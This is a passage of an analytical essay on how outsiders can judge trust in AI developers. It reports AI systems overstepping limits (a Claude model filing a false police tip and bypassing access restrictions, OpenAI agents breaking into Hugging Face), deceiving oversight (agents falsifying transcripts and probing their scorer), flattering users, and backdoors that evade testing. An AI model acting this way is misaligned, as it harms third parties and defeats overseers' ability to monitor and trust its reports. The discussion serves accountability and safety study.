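Interpretability researchers disagree about whether this work could eventually verify what a model is trying to do. In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained that nobody knew why a network's simple arithmetic produces its behaviour, which made it hard to certify that a model is safe. The ambitious hope is to work out the whole mechanism, as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues suggested that such work might even let researchers anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

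Cammarata's findings make this hope more plausible, because a mechanism with readable parts is easier to reconstruct. In principle, someone who understood the whole mechanism could see that a model would behave badly in a situation no test had included.

Others treat interpretability as one imperfect source of evidence among several. Anthropic's advice on its language explanations fits this view. The company reads them for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them. The audits so far also favour this view. Interpretability tools have helped auditors form good guesses, which they then confirmed by questioning the model or finding the data responsible, but the tools have also missed many planted aims and raised false alarms about models that had none.

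Interpretability can therefore give good reason to believe that a model has a particular bad disposition, if a second method confirms the finding, but it can't yet give good reason to believe that a model has none. When a method finds nothing, suspicion should fall only as far as the method's record of finding comparable planted aims justifies.

### Who has to be trusted

The IT manager considering Claude Mythos 5.2 can't run any of these methods herself, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights or training data. Her position is like that of the team with only API access. If Anthropic reports that it looked inside the model and found nothing alarming, she has to trust that the company chose suitable methods, applied them to the version she will use and published unwelcome results as well as reassuring ones. She could place some of that trust in an outside auditor instead, but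 only if the auditor had enough access to repeat the work.

With an open-weights model, she could hire a specialist to examine the same file that runs on her servers. Much of the recent work on neurons used open models for this reason. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the labs knows whether those techniques also work on models with unpublished designs, so success on open models is only indirect evidence about Claude.

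The manager could still ask Anthropic how often its auditors find a planted aim when they don't know which models have one, and how often they report one in a model that has none. Without those figures, she can't tell how much a report of "nothing found" should reassure her.

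## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and trust in a developer's process

An IT manager who accepts Anthropic's word about its own model is trusting the company's process. Outsiders seldom see much of a developer's process, but they saw more than usual in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and explained how it had come to release the update.

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* A user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

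OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The next day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on May 2, and Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

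### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trained each GPT-4o update with several reward signals, which score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

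Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one when users' ratings reach about 43% of the weight, so a series of modest changes could reverse what the model learns.

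OpenAI ran its standard checks on the update before release. Offline evaluations of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

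OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the updated model felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good figures and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

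### Competence, measurement and priorities

Several things went wrong, and they call for different remedies. OpenAI did not foresee that the combined changes would favour flattery, which was a failure of competence. People tend to give a thumbs-up to someone who agrees with them, so OpenAI might have expected the new signal to push the model towards flattery, though it would have had more trouble predicting how strongly.

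OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the A/B test made this failure of measurement worse. OpenAI had begun to reward answers that users liked, then checked the result by asking whether users liked it, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. An A/B test also reaches far fewer people than a full release. If 1 user in 10,000 describes an eating disorder in a given week, a test on 100,000 people includes 10 of them, and their conversations barely affect the average. A full release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would reach 50,000 of them.

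The decision to release the update was a failure of priorities. OpenAI had a vague warning and gave it less weight than its test results. At the time, it did not treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. A company with much better tests could still make this mistake when its staff notice something the tests don't cover.

OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test, to let problems with deception or personality block a release even without firm numbers, and to consider an opt-in trial phase before some launches. The new test should catch another flattering model. The second promise could prevent a wider range of failures, but outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps it, because they don't learn about updates a company decides not to release.

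### An unannounced change

Suppose a shopkeeper has been asking ChatGPT to criticise her business plans since January. She has checked its criticisms against her accounts, and most were right. On April 26 she asks whether to put her savings into a second shop, and ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant. Her careful checks were of a model that OpenAI had replaced the day before. The product's name was the same, and OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

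For three months she seemed to be relying on a model whose behavior she knew. She was also relying on OpenAI to keep that behavior the same or tell her when it changed, and she had no evidence about whether it would. The forum user quoted above asked when people would get an actual account of how the model differed from day to day. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. She can also protect herself by keeping a few old plans whose faults she knows and asking the model about them again every month or so. If it suddenly praised all of them, she would know its behavior had changed.

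This method works less well when the change affects few requests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. When its cybersecurity and biology limits applied, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden restriction in the model's system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who repeated 20 old questions would probably not encounter it. Users who had read the system card would know about the restriction but couldn't tell which answers it had weakened.

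### Evidence that is hard to fake

The shopkeeper can't watch OpenAI at work, so she needs signs of a careful process that a careless company would find hard to fake. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones publish a safety policy, finding one raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only 51%. If 30% of careful developers but 5% of careless ones would halt training for a month to fix a fault, learning that a developer had done so would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

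The table runs roughly from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | How a careless company could fake it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Write one and ignore it | Very little |
| Published test results | Choose easy tests and leave out bad results | Outsiders who can repeat the tests |
| Disclosed failure | Admit a small fault and hide a larger one | Other people who know what happened |
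| Kept commitment | Promise something vague, or something it would have done anyway | Precise wording and a deadline |
| Report required by law | Lie to the regulator | Penalties and the power to investigate |
| Staff who are free to speak | Get everyone who knows to give the same false account | The number of people who know |

The order can change with the details. An exact promise with a deadline may be worth more than a legal report that no official reads, and a test report is stronger evidence when an outsider reviews it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act harmfully on their own, together with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They did this as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. An early voluntary report like this is better evidence than the policy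 itself.

Actions that take a lot of time or staff raise a further difficulty, because a developer can easily claim them without carrying them out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several such actions. The company discarded three days of training in February after a model began exploiting its reward signals. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Readers can't confirm any of this directly, but hundreds of employees would know if the claim about the engineers were false. That claim is therefore fairly credible if those employees can safely contradict it.

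That condition is hard to verify from outside. OpenAI's testers had doubts in April 2025, and the public learned of them only because OpenAI chose to mention them. Anthropic agreed to let employees share confidential information for METR's investigation of the company's 2026 cybersecurity incidents. This is stronger than a general assurance that staff may speak, because someone outside the company will question them.

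### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, dated up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one.

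The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure what companies documented, which may differ from what they did. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A company could also earn points without doing anything to keep a promise. Several got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they made no models that produce either. The items were vague enough that two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of their 480 judgements.

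All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats. If a company keeps a promise that serves its own interests, that is weak evidence that it will keep its other promises.

OpenAI received a high score, yet four months later it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Two of the five items it missed were reporting its models' limitations and empowering its trust and safety teams. Neither matches the April failure exactly, but both are closer to it than most of the items OpenAI satisfied. Someone worried about flattery would have learned more from those two items than from the total score.

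Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what would count as keeping them, and public reports, about six months later, on what each company did. OpenAI's promise to list known limitations with each ChatGPT update largely meets the first recommendation, since anyone can read the release notes, but the commitment to "advance privacy" on the White House list does not.

Companies can also rewrite a promise before it constrains them. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, a critical timeline of events in 2026, reports that the company weakened its safety pledge. A revision can be reasonable if the original rule proved unworkable, but someone who relied on the old pledge needs to know that the company can change its pledges as well as its models.

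### A false tip to the police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

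Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police, who had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

For the first 72 days of the delay, Anthropic didn't know about the tip, and for the next 9 it knew but hadn't told the police. Nine days may be too long to wait to report a false statement in a murder case, but they don't suggest an attempt to hide it. The 72 days point to weak monitoring. In August, Anthropic had admitted that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run.

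The case appeared in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In other cases, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each of those agencies. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

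Admitting a failure is a reason for trust mainly when the company could have kept quiet. Users had been posting examples of the flattery for days before OpenAI published its first account, so admitting it did the company little further harm. The second account gives more reason for trust because it disclosed the testers' doubts, which OpenAI could have left out and blamed its tests alone. Anthropic could also have kept quiet about the tip to the Philadelphia police, which was in a spam folder and might well have stayed there if Anthropic had not reported it.

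Some caution is still in order. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Anthropic itself judged the impact "minimal", and the police evidently took the matter more seriously. A company could also build a reputation for candour by reporting many small faults while hiding a large one. Philadelphia has fairly good reason to expect Anthropic to report an incident that it finds, but much less reason to expect it to find one quickly.

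### More incidents or a better search

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many occur, how many it finds and how many it publishes. Suppose company A has 100 incidents, finds 60% of them and publishes all of those. Company B has 400, finds 10% and publishes half of those. A reports 60 and B reports 20, so a reader who compared the totals would prefer B, even though it had four times as many incidents.

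Anthropic's own count of break-ins rose because it examined more transcripts. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The total had risen by a third, while the number of break-ins per transcript searched had fallen about 2,500-fold. Neither change shows whether the models had become worse, because the first search covered the riskiest tests and the last covered almost everything.

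Incidents that outsiders find independently can help to estimate what share of its incidents a company finds and publishes. Suppose a company has published 20 incidents, and outside investigators find 10 from the same period without using its list. If 8 of the 10 were on the list, the company finds and publishes about 80% of its incidents, so the total is about 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25. If only 2 were on it, the total is about 100. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both sides tend to notice the same conspicuous cases.

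Nobody has enough data to do this for an AI developer yet. The UK AI Security Institute reported harmful actions by Mythos 5, but the report concerned the institute's own tests, so it doesn't show that Anthropic missed something in its own records. The timing of Anthropic's July search is more informative, because Anthropic began it after OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it had not looked in the same way before. A developer with no reported incidents may not have looked either.

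Legal duties could make the counts easier to compare. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But its definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so neither the flattering update nor the false tip would seem to qualify. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a law like this gives companies a reason to report incidents promptly but not to look for them sooner. Anthropic would have met the deadline in the Philadelphia case with six days to spare.

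### When a developer's interests include the user's

Hardin thought that trust depends on the other party having its own reasons to look after one's interests. If he is right, the shopkeeper can trust OpenAI to give her frank advice only when the company gains by it. It gains if she can recognise flattery, would leave because of it, and matters to the company as a long-term customer. OpenAI withdrew the update within days partly because the flattery was so obvious. A slightly flattering model might have kept its good ratings for years while leading some people to make bad decisions that they never traced back to it.

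The Philadelphia police were not customers, so they couldn't punish Anthropic by leaving. People in their position depend on the company's conscience, its reputation and the law.

Competition can weaken even a developer's concern for its customers. Suppose two rivals can each spend an extra month testing a model. The testing is worth 2% of a company's customers to it, through the scandals it avoids. If only one company tests, 5% of its customers move to the rival that released first. The outcomes for a company are then:

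| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +2% | −3% |
| Company releases at once | +5% | 0% |

The company does better by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. If both release at once, they end up with 0%, though each would have gained 2% if both had tested. If customers punish bad releases heavily enough that testing is worth more than 5%, each company should test regardless of what the other does.

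Anthropic gives much the same account of its position. It says it has put safety ahead of speed within the company, but that preventing a race to the bottom across the industry requires coordination with government. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for such coordination. OpenAI instead argues in its defence that tests will never catch everything and that real use reveals subtler problems. This is true, but it better supports trying an update on informed volunteers first than giving it to 500 million people unannounced.

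Critics compare these statements with what the companies do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or paused some of their work, "but neither is stopping". The Next Web contrasts Anthropic's call for a slowdown with its plans to sell shares to the public. In the example above, a developer could sincerely want both companies to test and still release immediately, so carrying on doesn't prove that the call is insincere. But the call is weak evidence of what the company will do when a rival is about to release.

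In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House and signed an agreement to police themselves. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A moral obligation changes the figures in the table only for a company that takes it seriously. A fine for skipping the tests would change the figures for every company, as long as the fine was larger than the value of 3% of a company's customers and a regulator could find out who had skipped the tests.

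## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and control after delivery

A customer with good evidence about a model and its developer's past conduct still depends on what the developer does next. The developer may replace the model, train the new one to refuse certain tasks, tighten the rules of use or stop supplying the customer. In 2026 two American courts considered whether this continuing control is a security risk, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

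### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

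In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

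Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

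### Two rulings

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description.

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to the Northern District of California, that left trust as the only "factor unique to Anthropic".

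On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The 2018 law in this case has a broader definition of supply chain risk, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes the majority's reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On this reading, a supplier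 can be a risk without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

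On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had announced no decision by November 20, and the designation stands until it acts. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

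### What Anthropic could still do

The department objected to what Anthropic might do later, so the strength of its objection depends on which powers the company kept. More good answers from Claude could not have settled the dispute, because the department already accepted that Claude worked well. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting.

Anthropic kept less control after delivery than most developers do. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic cannot alter a delivered copy, shut it down or see what the department asks it. Users of the ordinary commercial version are much more exposed to Anthropic's control, because its safeguards can detect what it considers harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

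Anthropic also could not technically enforce its two restrictions or directly see whether the department respected them, so it had to trust the department to keep to the contract. The government's lawyers cited an email from Michael as a sign that the department had begun to doubt Anthropic, but Lin pointed out that Michael had used the email to ask Anthropic to trust the department.

Anthropic did keep control over the next model. It can't update a delivered Claude model the way a software company updates a program, so it has to train a replacement. The majority relied on this when it rejected Anthropic's argument that the company had no "kill switch". Every new model gives Anthropic another chance to shape how Claude behaves, and the majority thought the department could not keep using old models "trapped in amber", a phrase that Bot Mutiny quotes.

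Good test results only partly answer this. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before anyone uses it in operations, and they would probably notice if it refused ordinary military tasks. But the department would still depend on Anthropic, because it would have to choose between an ageing model and a new one that didn't do what it wanted.

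Trained refusals obstructed a government agency in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone suspected malice. The episode gives some support to the majority's view that motive doesn't matter, because staff who need an answer don't get one whether the refusal is deliberate or accidental. It also shows a supplier using its influence over the model to remove an obstacle.

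### Open refusal and secret sabotage

The department might fear that Anthropic would openly refuse to support some lawful operation. It might also fear that Anthropic would accept every term and then secretly train a model to fail. The evidence for these two fears is very different.

Anthropic had shown that it would refuse openly. Michael also recalled being told in December 2025 that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could still reasonably avoid a tool that might require its supplier's permission during an operation. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case, argues in *AFPI Responds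 to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

There is much less evidence for secret sabotage. Lin found no articulable basis for expecting it, and the department's conduct suggests that the department didn't expect it either. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would be strange if he suspected the company of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

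The government could reply that people often rely on suppliers they distrust, like the customers in Baier's example who keep buying from a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. This explains well why the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement, but not why it was still trying to sign a new contract.

A signed promise to allow all lawful uses would have dealt with open refusal but not with sabotage, since a company planning sabotage would sign it too. In the California case, the government argued that its concern about secret changes held regardless of its contractual rights. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms. If the appeals court is instead right that the government acted because of the refusal itself, the risk at issue was mainly open refusal.

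Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic's conduct. She read it as aimed at intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, and Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The designation also makes suppliers harder to judge. If a company can be labelled a security risk for stating its limits, other companies have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, and the department will know less about what their models may refuse.

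Hegseth accused Anthropic of "betrayal". On Hawley's account of trust, betrayal requires a broken commitment, and Anthropic had never committed to the two disputed uses. The department could trust the company to keep its word and still not rely on it for work it had declined. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the department could do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

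The majority answered that contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the military, and that examining every such use would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty". This is partly persuasive, because a department that stopped buying Claude might still depend on it through other companies' products. The court was also reluctant to second-guess the military. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

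The designation also affected business customers with no part in the dispute, more than 100 of whom contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts. The designation was weak evidence of any danger for a company that uses Claude to write software, because it rested on military uses that such a company would never attempt.

### Downloading a model from a distrusted developer

The developer of an open-weights model has almost no control over a copy once a user has downloaded it. If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, the developer can't change or withdraw that copy, and it can't read the hospital's prompts unless the surrounding software sends them out. The hospital can also retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks. It could therefore have less to fear from the future conduct of a Chinese developer it distrusts but whose model it runs itself than from that of an American developer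 it likes but whose model it uses over the internet.

Downloading a model does not remove what its developer built into it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not influence the results during the tests. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

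The first two results look more like weak defences than a plot, since a developer can leave a model easy to hijack by doing little security training. The political results are better evidence of a disposition that suits the Chinese government. When the center later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English, so a hospital that tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

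The center belongs to a government that is competing with China, which is a reason to check the center's work. Anyone can check it because the weights are public, but outsiders can't repeat the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov in the same way.

Deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder to find than censorship. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that behaviour trained to appear only under certain conditions could survive later safety training, although their follow-up found that simple probes of the models' internal activity could detect it. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so an evaluator who only tested outputs and tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right one. Reading source code would not reveal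 the behaviour either, as with Thompson's altered compiler.

The same problem applies to American developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. That rating is useful to a customer who worries about a rogue employee or an intruder, but it can't reassure one who suspects the company itself.

### Which safeguard answers which worry

A customer can limit its dependence on a developer by keeping a fixed version of the model, running the model on its own computers, writing protections into a contract, lining up a second supplier, or paying for independent tests. Each of these addresses only some of the customer's concerns.

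| Worry | Fixed version | Self-hosting | Contract | Second supplier | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes the model worse | Helps until the customer needs a newer model | Helps if the customer decides when to update | Can require notice | Gives the customer somewhere to go | Finds visible changes if repeated for each version |
| The developer withdraws the model | No help if the developer hosts it | Keeps the current copy running | Can require a notice period | Helps | No help |
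| The developer reads the customer's data | No help | Helps if nothing leaves the customer's network | Forbids it, but breaches are hard to detect | No help | Little help |
| The model refuses a lawful task | No help | Helps only if the customer can retrain it | Helps if the developer agrees to change the model | Helps if the other model will do the task | Gives advance warning |
| The model has hidden bad behaviour | Preserves it | Limits what the model can reach | Little help | Allows comparison of outputs | May find it |

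A fixed version and self-hosting work best together. If the developer hosts the fixed model, the customer has to trust the developer's claim that it hasn't changed, and the developer can still retire it. A customer who holds the file can confirm that it is the same one as last year. However, the model falls behind newer ones, and any fault in it stays until the customer replaces or retrains it.

A second supplier offers less protection if both suppliers would withdraw for the same reason. If each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25% when their decisions are unrelated, but 5% when both would withdraw over the same request. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But employees of OpenAI and Google, two likely replacements, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity,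 so people at both companies shared at least some of its objections.

The Pentagon already had several of these protections. Its copies of Claude did not change between versions, Anthropic could not reach them, and the department tested each new version. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would be insufficient, or what milder measures the department had considered. Replacing Anthropic deals with its open refusals if the new supplier accepts all lawful uses. It does little about the risk of hidden behaviour, because nobody can fully inspect the new supplier's model either, and that supplier will also train the next version.

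## The Hugging Face break-in and trust in outside auditors

Unlike the Pentagon, most people who depend on AI systems can't test each new model before using it, so they need someone outside the company to examine what the company keeps private. In August 2026 METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of this kind and was unusually open about the terms it had worked under.

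In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which its AI agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

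Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and set the period, from June 26 to July 13.

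The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would help. It also excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR therefore examined the agents' dispositions in detail but hardly looked at the developer's process.

Within those limits, the investigators saw a lot of evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and several times received it. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

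OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. METR kept the right to describe the terms in outline and to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important without acknowledgement. METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI had not done so. This right is a useful safeguard, although readers have to rely on METR's statement.

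METR took no fee, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis. It also depends on companies to let it in, which creates a conflict of interest even without a fee. The investigators acknowledge knowing that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

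### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of each message's author. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The set seemed to hold only about 30% of the relevant activity.

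OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search and supplied the resulting transcripts, about 1,200 in all, some of them already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. METR concluded that it now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts only after receiving the larger set. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In early August METR had been willing to finish with the smaller set, as long as it could describe the gaps. Its report would then probably have missed the falsification. The transcripts OpenAI first selected left out most of the activity, though nothing suggests that it chose them to mislead anyone.

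### What the agents were trying to do

The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked out the code by other means, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

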